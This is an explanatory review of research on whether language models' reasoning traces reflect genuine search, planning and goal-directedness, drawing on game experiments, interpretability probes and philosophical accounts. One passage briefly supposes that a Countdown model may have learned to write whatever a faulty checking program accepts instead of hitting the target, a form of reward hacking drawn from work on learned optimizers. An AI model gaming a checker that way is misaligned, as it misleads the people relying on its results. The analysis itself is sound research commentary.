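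Lu and colleagues also give a formula for why wandering gets worse as problems deepen. Imagine a tree in which every position has two continuations, and m of the leaves at depth d are solutions. At each level, the solver keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q, and otherwise overlooks it. The chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

With q at 0.9, this gives:

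| Depth of the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 5.6% |

A solver that overlooks one branch in ten looks almost perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions.

The formula is illustrative and was not fitted to any model's behaviour. It assumes the omissions are independent and that the solver never notices them. It also treats every omission as a fault, whereas good search programs deliberately skip most of the tree. The important distinction is between skipping branches because they look unpromising and losing track of them.

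Lu and colleagues measured coverage directly by asking six models to list all the distinct orderings of a set of items, some of which were identical. Coverage fell as the number of orderings grew, first for the smaller models and eventually for OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well. The task requires visiting every leaf of the search tree, which few real problems require, and it also tests whether a model will keep writing a long list. The models date from early 2025, so the result doesn't set a limit for those of late 2026.

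### Four-in-a-row

The most detailed study of search trees uses a game that models are unlikely to have memorised. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Psychologists had already modelled how people play this game, so the language models could be compared with people.

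The May 2026 study began with a tournament of 27 models in which every pair played four games. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, return only summaries of their reasoning that leave out intermediate steps. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 traces from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and two settings of GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree containing only the moves that the trace explicitly considered. The first level holds the model's candidate moves, the second holds the opponent's replies, and later levels continue to alternate between the two. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, the average similarity between GPT-5's tree and the person's was 0.956. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 missed somewhat more moves at deeper levels, but it also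 added some that the person hadn't marked, so the totals were nearly equal. A simple program that collected every coordinate would not have worked, because models also mention squares when they are only describing the board.

Models with larger trees won more games, both across all the models tested and within families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The cleanest comparison is between two reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-120B, which use the same weights. The model built larger trees and won more often at the high setting than at the medium one, which suggests that the traces contribute to its play. But the high setting also gives the model more text in which to read the board and spot threats, so the gain may not come from the trees themselves.

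The models' trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and a range of 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study by Bas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depths of 4 to 6 plies for people, increasing with expertise. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because that study estimated people's search depth from the moves they made, while Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from their text. A model may also look ahead without writing it down.

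The number of candidate moves a model considered (its breadth) predicted its win rate. Depth made no detectable difference after controlling for breadth, but the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit of depth because it covered only 14 models and depth and breadth rose together.

### Two ways to use the same tree

A player can write out a deep tree and still choose based only on how good the first move looks. To find out which parts of the tree affected the choice, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the extracted tree, using formulas that each used the tree differently.

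All the formulas share a heuristic that scores a position. It adds up the player's features, such as pieces near the centre, two in a row and three in a row, and subtracts the opponent's. The *myopic* version scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The *full-tree* version scores the leaves and passes the values up by the minimax rule. A position gets the lowest value among its continuations when the opponent is to move, because the opponent will choose what is worst for the player, and the highest when the player is to move.

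Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each:

```
Current position
├─ A     score right after the move: +3
│   ├─ one reply        +2
│   └─ another reply    −4
└─ B     score right after the move: +2
    ├─ one reply        +1
    └─ another reply     0
```

Under the myopic rule, A is worth +3 and B is worth +2, so A ranks higher. Under the full-tree rule, the opponent is expected to find the reply that leads to −4, so A is worth −4, B is worth 0, and B ranks higher. In both formulas, each move's probability is proportional to e raised to its value, so the myopic version gives A a probability of 73% and the full-tree version gives B 98%.

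A third version mixes the two. The value of a move is (1 − γ) times its immediate score plus γ times the value passed up from below, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the example, A is worth 3 − 7γ and B is worth 2 − 2γ, so B is worth more than A once γ exceeds 0.2.

The researchers fitted the formulas to 13 models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B because it produced too few usable trees. The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13. On turns where only one version predicted the right move, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better.

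A myopic player can still block three in a row, because the heuristic counts the opponent's lines as well as the player's. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

The result also depends partly on the heuristic. When Chen and colleagues used a more general one, the myopic version still beat the full-tree version for all 13 models, but γ was no longer zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B on its high setting, 0.44 on its medium setting, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Any of these values would reverse the choice in the example, so the claim that these three models ignore the deeper moves entirely is too strong.

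The full-tree version may also be at a disadvantage because at least three quarters of the candidate moves had no reply under them. The 140 hand-transcribed trees contained 800 candidates and only 186 replies. Suppose the trace in the example also includes a move C, worth +1, with no reply. The full-tree rule now ranks C above B, because it scores C before the opponent has moved and B afterwards. This penalises moves whose replies were examined, so a model that looks more closely at the moves it is already inclined to play, and then plays one of them, would seem to be ignoring its own lookahead.

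Chen and colleagues checked that their method could tell the two rules apart. They generated artificial choices from each rule, and for 12 of the 13 models the method identified the correct rule for both sets of choices. This rules out an error in the fitting, but models could still use deeper moves in some way that neither rule describes, for instance by dropping a candidate as soon as they generate a strong reply to it.

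### Deleting parts of the search

A second experiment tested the text directly. For three of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph of a trace by its function and by the candidate move it belonged to. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, closed the reasoning and had the model choose again. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. The table shows how often the move changed:

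| Also deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest branch for a move the model had not chosen | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The chosen branch, except paragraphs about only the model's own next move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The chosen branch, except those and paragraphs about only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

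Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The branch for the chosen move mattered, so the models were using their traces. Deleting another branch had a small effect, but it would in a real search too, because removing a losing candidate leaves the winner in place.

Restoring the shallow paragraphs recovered nearly all of the original choices, and restoring paragraphs about replies added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect on the decision. But a restored paragraph may contain a verdict such as "this square looks strong", which the model could have reached by working through replies in the paragraphs that stayed deleted. Like deleting a plan from a finished maths trace, the experiment shows what the model needs when it chooses, but not everything that led to the choice. Resampling the trace from where the lookahead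 begins would be a better test.

The fitted formulas don't share this weakness, and the deletions don't depend on a heuristic. Together they are fairly good evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier where their dates are known, chose moves in this one game mainly by how good each looked immediately. Such a policy may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that often gets the board wrong three moves ahead could do better by not relying on those positions.

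### Life and death in Go

Go problems often force a player to look far ahead, unlike four-in-a-row. In a life-and-death problem, or *tsumego*, the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones, and the move is right only if it works against every reply. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 600 such problems in August 2026. In one version the models chose from four possible first moves, and in the other they had to find the move themselves.

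Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the traces into trees. Two experts checked 300 of them and agreed with 93 to 98% of the results, depending on the property. Bai and colleagues then calculated a score that they call Search Efficiency:

100 × (0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R))

W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. F is 1 if the trace explores the right move first and 0 otherwise. R depends on how late the right move appears, and is 0 if it comes first. Suppose a trace has four candidates, explores the right one second, and has 40% of its tree under that move. Then W is 0.6, F is 0 and R is 0.25, which gives a score of 35.

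| Solver | Accuracy, easy, four options | Accuracy, easy, open | Accuracy, hard, open | Search Efficiency, easy, four options | Search Efficiency, hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 27.8% | 4.4% | 39.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% | 47.3 | 15.4 |
| Monte Carlo search without guidance | 33.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 35.8 | 13.4 |
| KataGo | 97.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 96.9 | 41.5 |

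KataGo is a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search. Both programs could examine only 200 continuations per problem. A solver that split its effort evenly among four options, in random order, would average 32.5. By this measure, most of the language models were barely more organised than chance, even when they picked the right move more often than chance.

However, the score rewards a good first guess as much as a good search. A trace that considers only the right move gets 100 even if it checks nothing, while one that carefully refutes three wrong moves before finding the right one scores poorly. The score's close correlation with accuracy is therefore partly built in, although Bai and colleagues present it as a point in the score's favour. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more accurate than KataGo on the easy open problems, possibly because KataGo plays to win whole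 games and may choose a move elsewhere on the board.

The reference solutions averaged 2.8 moves for the easy problems and 11.9 for the hard ones. Kimi-K2.5's trees for the open problems were nonetheless about equally deep, at 4.8 levels on the easy set and 4.9 on the hard set, counting the verdict at the end of a branch as a level. Bai and colleagues also examined wrong answers by hand. The most common causes were never exploring the right move, accepting a line that a good reply would refute, and losing track of the board.

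Gemini's trees come from summaries of its reasoning, so their size is a poor measure of how much it searched. Outsiders also see only summaries for most other leading proprietary models, and as long as that is true, this kind of research can't establish how those models search.

### Search without words

A model could also search internally and write little or nothing about it. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for this in Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons by looping its internal state through the same four layers before it produces a token. Because its developers trained it with varying numbers of loops, researchers can stop it after any loop and read the answer it would give.

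Cui and Ye ran the model for 30 loops on each of 260 questions with four possible answers, and repeated every question with the answers in 25 different orders. At first the probability was spread across the options. Then one option usually became the most probable, and the model either settled on it or switched to another. The model first gave "fish" the highest probability when asked what starfish are, then switched to "echinoderm".

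A switch between answers counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops, another then led for at least three, and the model ended on the later one. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. The 34% must be a relative increase, because only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. If it meant percentage points, accuracy in the other cases would be about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. As a relative increase, it implies accuracy of about 39% in those cases.

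In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with about a third expected by chance. The model also kept changing its probabilities for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

The experiment shows that a model can drop an early favourite without writing "wait", and that the time it takes depends on the difficulty. Cui and Ye describe this as a structured search, but the question supplied all four options, so the model didn't have to generate any, and nothing in the experiment shows that it explored the consequences of one before turning to another. A quick association that later processing overrides would produce the same switches. Cui and Ye also didn't alter the model's internal state to see whether the early favourite affected what came next.

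## How to tell goal-directed search from a verbal habit

Whether Huginn's switches between answers count as a search depends partly on what "search" means. Part of the disagreement about reasoning traces is also about the meaning of the word. Researchers use "search", "planning" and "goal" for different things, and a model can have one without the others.

### Search, planning and having a goal

Search, as used so far, is a procedure in which a system generates options, evaluates them against a target and uses the evaluations to choose what to do next. The depth-first program that plays Countdown fits this definition whether or not it understands numbers.

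A system plans when it represents where an action leads, internally or in writing, and that representation affects its choice. Planning and search overlap, but each can occur without the other. A program that plays random Countdown moves to the end, discards attempts that miss the target and starts again is searching without planning, because it never works out where a move leads before making it. A poet who chooses a rhyme and then writes the line towards it is planning, even if no other rhyme came to mind.

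Having a goal is harder to define. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it would then lose a rook. Dennett holds that if many such predictions reliably succeed, the thing really has those beliefs and desires.

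This seems to make everything an intentional system, even the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. We can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that the supposition doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put. Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. He is less relativist in the later essay, where anyone may adopt or drop the stance but how well it works is an objective fact.

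*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead classifies a system by its internal process, calling it an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

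The two accounts differ on a table that lists a correct solution to every Countdown puzzle. Assuming that the table had the goal of hitting the target would predict its output very well, but the table runs no search. Reasoning models complicate this because much of their search, if it is search, happens in text outside the network. But the network takes that text as input before producing each new token, so it seems fair to treat the network and the text as one system.

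### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and then moves one way. To ask how far the mouse is pursuing the cheese, they assign a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. They then imagine an agent that wants the cheese and chooses each move with a probability proportional to

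e^(β × expected utility of the move)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the imagined agent moves at random, and higher values make it more reliable. MEG uses the β at which the imagined agent best predicts the real mouse:

MEG = average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best β − average log-probability under random guessing

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends only on whether the result could be an accident.

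Task difficulty also matters. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, an optimal agent's goal-directedness score fell because many other behaviors would also have reached the goal. By the same reasoning, correct answers to easy problems are weak evidence that a model is aiming for them.

MEG can't show whether a trace reflects goal-directed search or a verbal habit. Under MEG, any system whose actions are fully predictable is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against its own text. Scoring it against the correct answers makes more sense, but then the Countdown table gets the same score as a real searcher that gives the same answers. The score also depends on which situations a system encounters, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early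 difference leads them into different parts of the task.

### A target in the prompt and a lasting aim

If a model makes 32 when the target in the prompt is 32, and 23 when the target is 23, that is evidence that the target steers the output, but not that the model has an aim that persists from one task to the next. The number 32 presumably has no influence once the prompt is gone.

More successes of the same kind wouldn't reveal a lasting aim either, because several aims can produce the same successes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which. A Countdown model may likewise have learned to hit the number in the prompt or to write whatever the checking program accepts. These aims lead to different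 answers only where the checker has a fault, for instance if it accepts 25 + 3 + 4 with the 30 unused. Even then, the model's response to one fault in one game would reveal little about its aims in other tasks.

A local association is easy to mistake for an aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

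Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happens because keys and progress go together in the games the model has read about. It could also reflect a standing desire for keys, but that explanation is less simple. To make a case for it, researchers would have to find the same tendency in other games, and after renaming the key.

### Five tests

Researchers can use the following tests to check whether a model is searching for a target given in the prompt. In each test, they change something and observe how the model's behavior changes.

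If a model is searching, its text should change to suit a new target. Take the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4, and ask for 23 instead of 32. In the invented trace, the model aimed at 8, because 8 × 4 = 32. It should now aim at something like 20, because 20 + 3 = 23 and (30 − 25) × 4 = 20. Replacing "32" with "23" in the old sentences wouldn't be enough. A model could pass this test by remembering a solution for each target. It could also fail while pursuing the target if it misread the problem. Arghal and colleagues used a probe on GPT-OSS-20B's activations to decode a map of the grid it was moving through. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. However, the probe was only about 75% accurate, and editing single layers didn't change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model was using this map.

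The next test is whether the model's evaluations determine which branch it pursues. In the invented trace, the model rejects 25 + 4 + 3 because the 30 is left over. A researcher could keep the trace up to "Let me check that", remove the 30 from the puzzle and the opening line, and let the model continue. The same attempt is then correct, so a model that is searching should accept it and stop, while one with only a verbal habit might still write "this won't work". This experiment is easier to interpret than inserting a false verdict, because a model that overrules a false verdict may be checking well. The result can still mislead, because an evaluation may affect the next sentence without affecting the final choice, as with the myopic choices in four-in-a-row, or because the model may have made the evaluation internally before writing it.

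A model that is searching for a goal should also stop when it has met the target or can show that the target is impossible. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 can't make 100, because the most they can make is (1 + 2) × 3 × 4 = 36. A searcher should notice this or run out of combinations to try. But a real search program with a time limit may run out of time first, and a model that continues after finding an answer may be usefully checking it. A model can also learn to answer "no solution" whenever a puzzle looks hard, so the test needs to include solvable puzzles that look just as hard.

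If "wait" and "let me check" are only the usual wording of a procedure, the model should still be able to carry out the procedure without them. Banning such words has done little harm to accuracy overall, but this could be because the model kept checking in other words or because its checks never did anything. Planting an error while banning the words would distinguish these explanations by testing whether the model still corrects the error.

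Finally, goal-directed search should transfer to unfamiliar problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning tasks, such as moving packages between cities by truck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. After every name was replaced with a random string, which removed the meaning of actions such as "drive", Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93.

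A model can sometimes recognize a problem even when its names are scrambled. In four of the eight families, including Sokoban, a box-pushing game, Gemini often identified the original puzzle in its reasoning. It lost only seven tasks in the other four, so recognition can't explain most of its success. Some of that success might come from following a recipe. In block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, which takes care but hardly any search. Failure to transfer is also weak evidence that a model isn't searching, since a chess program searches but can only play chess.

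### A table, a coin and a silent searcher

Three constructed cases show what the tests can and can't distinguish. The first is a lookup table that stores a record of a real search for each puzzle on a long list and prints the one that matches the puzzle it is given. The second is a model that writes a direct solution, inserts "wait" whenever a coin lands heads, and continues the solution unchanged. The third is a model that searches inside its network and prints only an answer or "impossible".

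| Test | Stored search record | Random "wait" | Silent searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed target | Passes if the new puzzle is on the list | The solution changes but the use of "wait" doesn't | Passes |
| Changed evaluation | Fails, because it prints the stored lines whatever came before | Fails | The text offers nothing to change |
| Stopping | Passes on listed puzzles | Fails on impossible puzzles | Passes |
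| Banned wording | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Unfamiliar problems | Fails | Depends on its direct solutions | Passes |

The table's output accurately describes a real search that a program ran earlier, so a valid trace does not prove that the system printing it is searching. Testing the system on new puzzles quickly reveals a table, because a complete one would be too large to build easily. There are over 440 million puzzles with four numbers and a target all between 1 and 100.

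Banning words is the weakest test because it gives the same result in all three cases. It is informative only when combined with planted errors. The coin-tossing model would write "wait" equally often after right and wrong steps, but the OLMo-3 model that Kou and colleagues tested wrote it about three times as often after an error.

A model that searches without writing out its steps passes every test that checks only its answers, but so would a model that had learned a quick method for each kind of problem. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

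### Plans inside the network

Reading a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later tokens, but the task requires no plan. For planning, they require that the model's internal representation of a word cause it both to write that word later and to make the text before it fit the word.

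The simplest task is to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it must already represent the noun in some form. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time when "an" was correct. The two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features helped the 4B and 8B models in cases where they had failed. On rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

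In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues proposed similar criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for an internal feature that promotes a particular later word, and suppress it well before that word is due. They call it planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later word disappear. If the word disappears only when they suppress the feature immediately before it, they call it improvisation.

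They tried this on Gemma-2-2B with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line, and that suppressing "rabbit" led it to end the line with "habit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met the criteria, so it had apparently chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

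Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma could solve, the method classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. One task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6. A feature for the "2" was active before the model opened the first bracket, and suppressing it led the model to write a different program, which failed. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model. With so few tasks, though, the planned ones may have happened to be harder.

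*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that information can be readable in a model without affecting its output. In all three model families tested, information about the coming rhyme became readable at the line break as the models got larger, but the information at that position affected what the model wrote only in Gemma-3-27B.

In most of these cases, the model plans a single word in advance. That meets the definition of planning, but search also requires comparing alternatives. Haiku's two rhymes come closest to search, though a line of verse needs much less lookahead than a Countdown puzzle.

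### Two planning abilities

Planning may also involve abilities that don't develop together. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed the answers of open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters to 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. The simplest good description of the results assumed that each question required two abilities at once:

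chance of a right answer = chance of success on the first ability × chance of success on the second

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is knowing which actions are possible now and what they would change. Structural enumeration is working out which situations are reachable at all and which steps every solution has to include. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, so a model with a 90% chance of getting one right and a 20% chance of getting the other right would be correct only 18% of the time. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer traces, but structural enumeration hardly changed.

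Lu and colleagues suspected that models revisit old positions because they don't keep a list of where they have been. Huang and colleagues gave models files for keeping separate lists of positions to explore, positions already visited and dead ends. Seven of eight models were no more accurate overall than with ordinary reasoning, so the missing list can't be the whole problem.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about whether a situation could be reached. Its accuracy was 56.9% with ordinary reasoning. When it had to write a program to list the reachable situations, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs contained mistakes. With a complete, verified list in the prompt, accuracy was 70.0%. A false list lowered accuracy by 22.8 points compared with no list, whereas irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The model's answers therefore depended on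 the list it read, as they should in a search, but it couldn't reliably produce such a list itself.

This evidence doesn't fully support the name "structural enumeration". A complete list barely helped with the two other kinds of question that depended most on the second ability. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.3% on one and rose from 6.9% to 10.0% on the other.

### Recognising an impossible goal

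If the two abilities are separate, a model can take sensible steps towards a target without being able to tell that no steps will reach it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 50 tasks described in ordinary language, checking every action against a hidden formal version of the task. Ten of the tasks were impossible, such as a delivery to a city without a truck.

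Across four models and nine ways of prompting them or running them as agents, the models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Thirteen of the 32 came from one task, in which a robot had no free gripper to pick anything up. The models rarely gave up, whether or not a solution existed, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. When they acted step by step, they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most failed attempts ended with an illegal move.

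Making the models follow a search procedure didn't help either. One method had them propose several continuations, score each one and extend the best. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate on solvable tasks for three of the four models.

The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without reasoning training, so these results don't extend to models that learned to write long traces by reinforcement learning. For those, they cite only an older finding that OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of impossible block-stacking tasks. A model may also miss an impossible task because it pursues the target but enumerates possibilities poorly, so a low score alone doesn't show that its traces are a verbal habit.

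### Is a habit of searching still searching?

Some researchers think the way models learn to reason already shows that their reasoning is a verbal habit. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that a chain of thought is a constrained form of imitation. In their account, telling a model to think step by step makes it more likely to write text that looks like a worked solution, and each step makes another similar step more likely. Such text often ends in a right answer in the training documents, so accuracy can rise without the model understanding why one step follows from another.

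On this view, models should do badly on problems with a new structure and be sensitive to wording. Shao and Cheng give the example of arithmetic in an unfamiliar system of symbols. They report no experiments, and their argument concerns prompting more than reinforcement learning. Some evidence fits the view well. DeepSeek-R1 did worse when Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names, and student models that copied "Wait" from shuffled traces wrote it before there was anything to reconsider.

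Gemini's small losses fit the imitation account less well. The prompt stated the rules of each task, but Gemini still had to apply them to meaningless symbols. Shao and Cheng count the manipulation of abstract symbols, independent of their surface form, as part of true reasoning. If imitating patterns at a more abstract level can include that, imitation no longer contrasts with reasoning.

A more direct reply is that a model that searches out of habit is still searching, because how a system learned a procedure is a separate question from whether it carries the procedure out. Someone who learned long division by copying a teacher still divides. Valmeekam and colleagues' loop-free maze model had learned by imitation alone, yet nearly all its correct paths on new loop-free mazes followed a valid search.

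This reply applies only to habits that include the search procedure. The students that wrote "Wait" on their first line also had a habit, but it involved no search. A model could pick up either kind of habit from text, so the fact that it learned by imitation doesn't show which kind it has. The puzzle without the 30 could show this. If a model now accepts 25 + 4 + 3, the result of its check is determining what it does next, wherever it learned to write "let me check".
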